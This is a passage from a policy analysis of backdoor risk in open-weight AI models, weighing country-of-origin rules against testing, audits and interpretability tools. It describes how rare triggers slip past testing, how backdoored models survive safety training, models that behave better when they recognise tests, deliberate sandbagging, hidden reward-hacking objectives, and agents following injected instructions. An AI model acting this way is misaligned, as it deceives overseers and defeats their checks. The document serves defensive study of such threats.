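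The cases show that people can interfere with AI systems at an American company and at a Chinese one, but not how often it happens. There are only a few cases, and they came to light because the results were conspicuous or rumours spread, so a backdoor that stayed hidden would not be among them.

A country rule depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, the chances of harmful implanted behavior in the foreign and the domestic model. When these chances are small, each is roughly a sum:

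risk ≈ insider acting alone + owner + state acting through the publisher

Outside poisoners add to the risk as well, but by about the same amount in every country. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances per 10,000 models are as follows:

| | Insider | Owner | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign publisher | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Domestic publisher | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Domestic publisher with weak internal checks | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

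The totals in the first two rows are the values of *p* and *q* used earlier, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. Insiders and owners add the same risk in both rows, so the entire benefit of switching to the domestic model, *p* minus *q*, comes from the state column. The objection about insiders therefore doesn't refute the case for a country rule. But in this example the approved model still carries half the risk of the one it replaces, so a buyer who checks only the publisher's country is making a mistake.

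The third row is a bigger problem for rules based on the publisher's country. If a domestic publisher lets too many people change its training data without review, the buyer gains nothing by switching to its model. Differences between two companies in the same country could be larger than the average difference between countries.

The real numbers are much harder to estimate. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, which gives some support to people who worry about governments. But they are writing about the security of American developers, and one of their main fears is that a foreign intelligence service will recruit an employee. The state column for an American model therefore has to include China as well as the United States, whose government could also pressure a publisher.

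A buyer comparing two publishers would want to know how many people at each can change post-training data without a second person's approval. Publishers have reasons not to disclose this. Anthropic, for example, left parts of its roadmap out of the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections.

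## Governments that have tampered with trusted suppliers

Critics of country-of-origin rules also point out that governments have secretly used companies that customers trusted because of where they were based. The best-documented cases involve encryption, and most of the governments suspected or known to be behind them were Western. These cases are evidence that states will secretly use a trusted supplier, but no comparable case involving AI weights is public.

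### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines for encrypting messages. Many governments trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. They didn't know that American and West German intelligence owned the company.

Crypto's American connection began in 1951, when its founder, Boris Hagelin, made a "handshake deal" with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The National Security Archive takes that phrase from a secret 96-page CIA history. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich to run the company together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, explains that the agencies bought the company through intermediaries and that almost none of its employees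 knew who the owners were. Each agency held half the shares until the CIA became sole owner in 1994, the Crypto Museum writes. The CIA sold the business in 2018.

A cipher machine of this kind mixes the message with a stream of characters that should look random. In the weakened machines, the stream had patterns that American codebreakers could exploit, in some models because it repeated too soon. These machines still encrypted and decrypted every message correctly, so customers noticed nothing wrong in ordinary use. Crypto sold sound machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to most others.

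Daily Sabah (2020) reported that some 120 countries bought from Crypto, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several in South America. Dobson and colleagues put the figure at over sixty, close to the number of customers named in the CIA history. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought its machines. Even so, roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s came from Crypto machines, according to Daily Sabah.

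Some of Crypto's own engineers nearly exposed the scheme. Peter Frutiger had apparently repaired the machines in Syria without permission, and the company dismissed him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, later designed a much stronger cipher, which went into 50 machines before executives noticed and stopped production. Honest staff made the secret harder to keep, but managers who knew about it could overrule them.

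Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He had known nothing about the weakened machines, but after his release he told journalists about his suspicions. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto's products, which the company denied. Several countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon started buying again. Proof came only in February 2020, when *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) and reports by German and Swiss broadcasters revealed details from the leaked CIA history.

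A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto. The Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek. The inquiry nevertheless considered the operation legal, Swissinfo reported, and the countries whose messages the agencies had read said very little.

A buyer who checked Crypto's nationality would have found a Swiss company with Swiss engineers, and checking its ownership would not have helped because the owners were hidden. A test of foreign control, like the one in section 1532, works only if officials can find out who is in control. Supporters of country rules can still cite Crypto as evidence for one of their own premises, that secret access to a widely used product is valuable enough for a state to spend decades protecting it. That premise applies to the Chinese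 government as much as to the US government.

### Dual_EC and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption also depends on random numbers, because a key that an eavesdropper can predict gives no protection. Dual_EC is a method for generating random numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in the mid-2000s after the NSA championed it, as CIO reported.

The method uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. This allows a back door:

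1. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It calculates *s* × *Q* and outputs most of the digits of the result, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It then calculates *s* × *P* and uses the result as its next secret number.
3. Whoever chose the constants could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*.
4. That person sees some output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiplies each candidate by *d*. Since *d* × *s* × *Q* = *s* × *P*, one of the answers is the generator's next secret number.
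5. Further output shows which candidate is right. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this weakness publicly in 2007. Nobody can tell from *P* and *Q* whether anyone knows *d*, so users who had the complete design still had to trust whoever chose the constants. Similarly, users of open weights can have every number in the file and still have to trust the publisher.

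No one has proved that the NSA knew *d* and used it. Documents leaked in 2013 by the former contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and *The New York Times* reported that they appeared to confirm the NSA had planted this flaw. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

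The American company Juniper used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with its own *Q*. The software was supposed to hide Dual_EC's output by passing it through a second generator, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with another value. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then read the private traffic passing through the firewalls.

Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code, which also let attackers log in remotely. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues describe the attackers as unknown. Juniper's first repair only restored its earlier *Q*, according to CIO. The firewalls therefore still contained a generator that the blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) had called "potentially backdoored". A few weeks later, Juniper promised to remove it.

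It is well established that someone replaced *Q*, but not who. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government was responsible, but did not name it. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the hackers worked for China and that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC because the Pentagon insisted. If both claims are right, hackers working for China exploited a weakness that the US government had asked for, and American customers were among those exposed. Buyers who trust their own government may therefore still be at risk from a back door it requested.

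### What the law can require of a technology company

The CIA bought Crypto AG, and the NSA promoted Dual_EC through a standards body, so neither agency needed to legally compel a company. But Western governments can also compel companies to help them, and critics compare these powers with the duty to assist in China's National Intelligence Law.

In the United States, the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance can order a company to give technical help with an interception and keep it confidential. These powers are for collecting communications, so using them to plant a harmful behavior in a published model would be a considerable stretch. The All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other decisions, is more open-ended. In 2016 the FBI used it to obtain an order that Apple write software to weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone.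 Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. A judge in New York refused a similar request, and the courts never settled whether the government can force a company to write code.

FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, argued in a brief for Anthropic that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about how to design its model. If courts accept this, an American publisher would also have a strong defence against an order to change its weights.

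Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets a minister give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which may require the operator to be able to remove encryption it has applied. A national security notice can require other steps the minister considers necessary, including help for the intelligence services. A judicial commissioner must approve either notice, and the recipient normally can't disclose it. The act defines operators broadly enough that a company running a hosted chatbot might count as one, but it is less clear that a company would count if it only publishes weights for others to run.

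A 2018 Australian law covers anyone who develops or supplies software for an electronic service with users in Australia, which could include a publisher of weights. Officials can require a company to provide help it is already able to give or to build a new capability. They may not require a "systemic weakness," one that affects a whole class of technology, but the law allows weaknesses aimed at a particular person's devices. Requiring a hidden behavior in weights that thousands of people download would probably break that rule, though an agency might argue that the behavior is selective if only one target would ever type the trigger.

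None of these laws mentions model weights, and neither they nor the Chinese law plainly authorises changing them. The Western laws have narrower purposes and require more procedure, and companies have refused demands and gone to court. But if an AI developer received a secret British notice, its customers would know no more about it than about a secret Chinese order.

### Open pressure on American developers

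American officials have also tried openly to influence models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of such an ideology is "diversity, equity and inclusion". A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

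The order applies only to federal purchases, and vendors can meet part of it by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. But a company might retrain its main model to satisfy federal buyers and then sell or publish the same weights elsewhere, so customers in other countries would receive the changes too. This would be political influence on the model, but not an implanted behavior if the publisher is open about it.

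Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses," and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to press reports, officials had also threatened to compel the company under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. On 3 March Hegseth instead designated Claude a supply-chain risk under the 2018 procurement law, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

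Much of the case concerned what a developer can do to its own model. In a memorandum, the Pentagon pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights. It also noted that one of the company's executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and stated that it had no back door or remote "kill switch."

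In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic denied having a kill switch, but this didn't persuade them, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever.

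Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

A federal judge in California had already set aside a separate designation under another law on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful security threat and that the government had punished the company for protected speech, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Washington court's ruling left the other designation in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked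 power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. The case was still open that month, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

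Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions, so they don't count as implanted behavior. But the majority's reading could apply to many other publishers, since most train their models to refuse some requests. The argument about future versions is weaker for open weights, because the publisher can't alter a copy the Pentagon already has. Customers elsewhere may have more to fear from a supplier that quietly gives in and retrains its model to suit the government.

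### Whether open societies expose tampering sooner

Defenders of country rules reply that tampering is rarer, or at least harder to hide, in countries with independent courts, a free press and whistleblowers. The Anthropic dispute partly supports them, because the company could publicly refuse the Pentagon and challenge it in two courts. The older cases provide a rough test of how quickly tampering is exposed.

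| Case | Start | First detailed public warning | Strong public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970, when the agencies bought it | Mid-1990s | 2020 |
| Dual_EC | Mid-2000s | 2007 | 2013, though the NSA's role is still unproven |
| Juniper's replaced constant | 2012 | 2015 | 2015 |
| British order to Apple over encrypted backups | January 2025 | February 2025 | April 2025, when a tribunal confirmed Apple's legal challenge |

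People in open societies exposed most of these cases. Journalists published the CIA history, researchers explained the flaw in Dual_EC, and Juniper reported its own breach. The order to Apple leaked within weeks, perhaps because a large company had to carry it out and objected. Similar disclosures would be much more dangerous for an engineer or journalist in China. But American whistleblowers also take serious risks. Snowden faces criminal charges in the United States and lives in Russia.

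Courts did little in the two long-running cases, and the exposures came late. Crypto AG's customers waited about 25 years for a detailed accusation and about 50 for proof. Juniper's altered constant went unnoticed for three years. Publishers often replace their leading AI models within a year, so a backdoor that stayed hidden for even three years could do all its damage before anyone exposed it.

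The table lists only tampering that became public, so a typical case may stay secret for longer than these did. There is no similar list for China, which could mean that Beijing has tampered less or has hidden it better. Open weights somewhat reduce this difference in exposure, because researchers in any country can download a Chinese model and test it without help from a Chinese whistleblower.

### Buyers in third countries

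An American agency has little reason to fear that the NSA will spy on it through an American model. A ministry in India or Argentina has more reason to worry, because both countries bought from Crypto AG and the American and Chinese governments are both foreign to them. American courts and newspapers might eventually expose an operation against them, but American law protects foreigners abroad from surveillance much less than it protects Americans.

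In the earlier illustrative figures, a Chinese model had 10 chances in 10,000 of containing a harmful implanted behavior and an American one had 5. State interference accounted for 6 of the 10 but only 1 of the 5, because the buyer was American. If an Argentine ministry puts state interference at 4 instead of 1 for the American model, its estimate of the total risk from that model is 8. Switching from the Chinese model then lowers the risk by 2 in 10,000 instead of 5. If the possible harm is the same, the switch is worth less than half as much to the ministry as to the American agency.

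The figures would also differ for Taiwan, which has far more to fear from Beijing than from Washington, and for Iran, which has far more to fear from Washington. Two buyers can agree on every fact about a publisher and still be right to choose different models, because the publisher's government has different reasons to target each of them.

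## The case for testing models and regulating uses instead

Ministries in Argentina and Taiwan fear different governments, but they can run the same tests on the same model weights. Many critics of country-of-origin rules want regulators to rely on such tests, along with rules about how people may use a model. They would accept a Chinese model for most jobs if it passed demanding tests, and reject an American one that failed. They would place the strictest limits on uses where a failure would do the most damage.

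This approach has the advantage that it doesn't depend on who implanted a behavior, since a backdoor is in the weights whether an insider or a government put it there. But the approach works only as well as the tests do, and a hidden trigger is one of the hardest things to test for.

### Two letters from industry

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models at a much lower price. Press reports then suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models, though a White House official called this "baseless speculation." Two groups of companies wrote letters against restrictions.

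The larger group signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and DoorDash, whose use of Chinese models the House committees were investigating.

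The letter doesn't mention China. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads it as an attempt to stop the US from banning or limiting open models in the name of safety. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control of their own data. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect," whereas many independent researchers can examine an open one. They favour benchmarks, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms."

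A rule that waits for demonstrated harm is poorly suited to hidden triggers. Nobody can demonstrate the harm from a trigger that nobody has found, so the rule would not prevent the first attack. The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, which is much easier to inspect.

Most of the signatories have money at stake. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other developers' models, benefit when those models are cheap. She suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models it can release.

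The other letter was explicitly about Chinese models. The Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 American startups, sent it to President Trump, the commerce secretary and the White House science chief. The startups asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, and for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide," as quoted in Homeland Security Today's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. One founder predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die," according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. If he is right, the cost of exclusion, *C*, is high for these companies, but that isn't evidence about *p*, the chance that a Chinese model contains something harmful.

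Anthropic signed neither letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he opposes banning open models but doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He called for stronger safety testing of all models, open and closed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open models, so it has a commercial interest too.

### The same tests for every publisher

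Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* offers the most developed testing proposal. Under its plan, an official tester would examine every highly capable model before release and keep testing it afterwards. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Only models that passed could enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. A government institute has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, and this suggests that such reviews are feasible.

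Proposals differ on who should test the models. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill in Congress would have a government centre oversee a network of approved auditors. Just Security's ideal tester is a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept.

Just Security adds that China could hardly object, since it already screens models before public release. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese screening mainly concerns political content.

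The plan has two gaps in how it handles implanted behavior. Withdrawing a model would not affect copies already downloaded. More importantly, the three tests measure what a model could do if it helped an attacker or escaped control, so a model that wrote insecure code for just one defense contractor could pass all of them.

Uren (2026) makes a more practical case against a ban in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published by Lawfare. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese publisher Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

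Uren concludes that American companies have good reasons to use Chinese weights, because they are cheap, users can host them privately, and they have proved useful for security work. He also concedes that people can quickly remove the safeguards from open models. The episode doesn't show that GLM 5.2 is free of implanted behavior, though.

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, took the opposite view that month. He wrote to the commerce secretary that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances." He asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models and for support for American alternatives (Cotton 2026). He is right about the limits of auditing, but they apply equally to the American models that contractors would use instead.

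### What would replace a ban

Opponents of a ban have suggested several safeguards, which would have different effects on a hidden trigger:

| Measure | How it works | Effect on a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Auditors examine a model before and after release | They may find the trigger, depending on their methods and luck |
| Labels | Companies disclose which model is inside a product | Users learn which products to fix once somebody finds a trigger |
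| Limits on sensitive uses | An untrusted model may do routine work but not, for example, run a power grid | The trigger remains, but it can do less damage |
| Isolation | The model runs without internet access and with few tools | The model can't send data out, but it can still write insecure code |
| Retraining | The user trains the model further to remove unwanted behavior | The trigger may disappear, but the user can't easily confirm it |

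Some companies already limit uses by choice. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes between uses. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including some in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and sets the same requirements for suppliers from every country.

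This approach has support in China too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, observes that a model's risk can change greatly with its surroundings even if its abilities stay the same. But it adds that nobody can easily track where open weights end up. A regulator can inspect a power company's control room, but would find it much harder to notice that a small supplier to that company has put a downloaded model in a maintenance tool.

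Retraining is the least dependable of these measures. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that known backdoors often survived standard safety training. Training meant to expose bad behavior sometimes made the models better at recognizing their trigger, so they only appeared safer. Hirundo's repair of Qwen3-Coder worked, but the company knew what differences to look for and could measure them again afterwards.

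### What ordinary tests find

Behavioral testing means giving a model many prompts and checking its answers. It requires only the ability to run the model, so it works on hosted apps as well as downloaded weights. It is good at finding weaknesses that show up often.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their work. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads incoming email would want to know this regardless of its view of China. These are ordinary security weaknesses and aren't evidence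 that DeepSeek hid anything.

A more basic problem with testing is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of bad behavior fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose to about 8% when researchers weakened the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. Nobody had implanted this behavior, but someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could use the same ability, much as Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

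### Why a rare trigger survives thousands of clean tests

Suppose a tester runs *n* prompts, chosen at random from the kind of work the model will do, and sees no failures. If the model really failed on a fraction *f* of such prompts, the chance of this clean result would be

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a model fails on 0.03% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests is about 5%. A tester who sees none can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly this limit. An ordinary bug that affected one request in 1,000 would have appeared about ten times in those tests.

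Suppose a model always writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain firm's name, which happens in one prompt in 10 million. A tester who runs 10,000 random prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including the name, so the tester will almost certainly conclude, correctly, that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of prompts. But that figure is an average over all users' prompts, and the firm will get insecure code every time its name appears in a prompt.

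The clean result should barely change the tester's opinion. If the tester put the chance of such a backdoor at one in 1,000 before the tests, it should be about one in 1,001 afterwards. A tester would need 30 million random prompts for a 95% chance that at least one included the name. If the trigger were instead three random tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, there would be about 119 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 3,800 years.

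Testers do much better if they can guess which trigger an attacker would choose. A contractor can write prompts that include its own name, customers and products, and some future dates. Suppose the contractor's list has a 60% chance of including the trigger, and the tests catch 90% of the triggers on the list. Testing then misses 46% of backdoors, and a clean result lowers the estimated risk of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,200. In the earlier illustration, switching from a foreign to a domestic publisher lowered the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, so well-chosen tests could reduce the risk about as much as changing the publisher's country. However, the 60% is invented, and nobody knows how often testers would guess correctly.

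A trigger that only makes bad behavior more likely is harder to detect, even for a tester who guesses it. Suppose a model normally writes insecure code in 30% of tasks, and a firm's name raises this to 36%. A tester needs roughly 1,000 tasks with the name and 1,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. Checking 2,000 names takes about two million tasks. At the usual statistical threshold of 5%, around 100 harmless names would also look suspicious by chance, and the tester would have to recheck them.

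### Blind audits

To learn how well auditors do when they don't know what to look for, researchers give them a model with a flaw that only the researchers know about. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to give answers that an automated grader would score highly, including by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

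Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, giving the model unusual prompts and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

Someone who downloads open weights is between these two positions. They can examine the model's internal activity, as the successful teams did, but most publishers don't release the training data. The experiment was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because an auditor in such a game has good reason to suspect there is something to find. A company examining Qwen doesn't know whether the model contains implanted behavior, so if it finds nothing, it can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed.

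Automated auditors could make such investigations much cheaper. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the same model that the four teams had examined. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

Other audits have gone worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, only some of which deliberately performed badly in some tests, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Training the models on a single correct example recovered the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement wasn't proof of deception. In the secret-loyalty experiments mentioned earlier, auditors who did not know whom a model favoured failed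 to detect the loyalty.

### Tools that search for triggers

An auditor can also work backwards from the weights to find the trigger instead of guessing it. The method described earlier for fine-tuned models does this, but it requires a trustworthy base model.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, removed that requirement in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner works in three steps:

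1. It gets the model to output text that it has memorised.
2. It searches this text for fragments that might be part of a trigger.
3. It tries those fragments as inputs and looks for unusual answers and internal activity.

An auditor using the scanner needs the weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or what it activates. The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many as the largest model tested. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a model that writes a different security flaw into each program would be harder to detect.

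No scanner can guarantee that it will find every possible backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a model with a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and nobody has reported such a backdoor in a published language model. A scan that finds nothing therefore rules out only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

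### Inspecting internal activity

Auditors can also examine the numbers that a model computes while it works. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise one pattern in those numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task, quickly enough to use during the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, their probes ranked the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But colleagues had created those backdoors for research, and MacDiarmid's team cautioned that models which became deceptive in other ways might not show such a clear pattern.

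Anthropic's tool for turning a model's internal activity into text is more flexible because auditors don't have to choose a pattern in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which uses two copies of the model being examined. One learns to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the numbers.

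Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. In a benchmark on investigating a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors with the tool did better than those without it, and they sometimes succeeded without the training data. The team has also released versions for popular open models. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so auditors need to confirm what they read by other means.

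All of these tools have trouble detecting a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared. The internal activity that would reveal the backdoor may be absent while the model is working normally, so inspecting that activity on 10,000 ordinary prompts can miss it, just as reading 10,000 ordinary answers can. Internal inspection is more promising as a monitor that runs whenever the model is in use, because it has a chance to catch the trigger when it first appears. Users of downloaded weights would have to run that monitor themselves.

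Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. He reports that newer models do more of their reasoning unwritten, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic now runs monitors on its own models based on tools that translate internal activity into text, and investigators use internal evidence to work out why a model misbehaved. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A buyer can reasonably use them to find leads and investigate incidents, but not to certify that a model has no backdoor.

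### What testing achieves

Testing is most valuable for ordinary failures, which affect far more users than any known backdoor. Weak resistance to jailbreaks, insecure code and agents that follow an attacker's instructions cause harm whether or not anyone intended them. Tests can find these problems in models from every country, including a domestic model that an insider has made worse.

Tests also limit what an attacker can do. A backdoor that activated on one prompt in 1,000 would almost certainly appear in 10,000 random tests, so an attacker has to choose a much rarer trigger. A rarer trigger will reach fewer victims unless the attacker has some way to get it into their prompts. If potential victims also test the model with their own names, the attacker has to avoid the most obvious triggers.

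In many uses, people can check a model's output instead of the model. The contractor in the payments firm story could have sent the generated code to a security reviewer, who might have noticed that one customer could read another's records. The reviewer wouldn't need to know about the trigger or who had planted it. Such checks work well for code and calculations, which people can verify independently, but less well for medical or military advice, where an error may show up only after somebody has acted on it.

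Testing is more useful for open weights than for hosted apps in one respect, because a downloaded file doesn't change. If researchers find a backdoor in one copy of Qwen, everyone whose file has the same hash knows they have it too. A clean result also remains valid for that file, within the limits of the tests, but not for models derived from it. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so anyone who adapts a tested model needs to test it again.

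## Whether a clean release history is evidence of clean models

A test covers one file, but publishers like Alibaba and Google have released many models, and outsiders have been examining them for years. Some buyers therefore judge a new model partly by its publisher's release history, which they consider clean if nobody has found an implanted behavior in any earlier model. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people were to find an implanted behavior if there was one.

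### The case for trusting a long record

A buyer can use reputation to compare two publishers from the same country, which a country-of-origin rule can't do. An established publisher also has more to lose from a proven backdoor than an unknown one does, because customers might drop all its other models too.

A long record also means that outsiders have had more chances to find any behavior the publisher implanted. The publisher can't take back open weights, so researchers can examine a file from 2024 with any tool invented later. A publisher that implants a behavior therefore risks detection by methods that don't exist yet.

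At a meeting of 12 participants from six American government agencies, some said they vet the makers of proprietary software by past dealings and earlier products, because they can't see how the company writes its code (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). With open-source software, they may not know who the developers are, but they can watch the work itself. An open-weight model is more like proprietary software, since users know the publisher's name but see little of the training.

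This argument doesn't favour either side in the dispute over Chinese models. As of December 2025, no deliberate backdoor had been verified in any advanced AI system, so Alibaba, Google and Meta all had clean records in this sense. If a long clean record is a reason for trust, a new Qwen model from Alibaba deserves more trust than the first model from a new American company.

### How much a clean record should change an estimate

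Suppose that a dishonest publisher implants a behavior in every release and an honest one never does. Let *p* now stand for the buyer's initial estimate that the publisher is dishonest, and *d* for the chance that outsiders would by now have found the implant in any one release. A dishonest publisher gets through *n* releases undiscovered with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ, while an honest one always has a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance that a publisher with *n* clean releases is dishonest is

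*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

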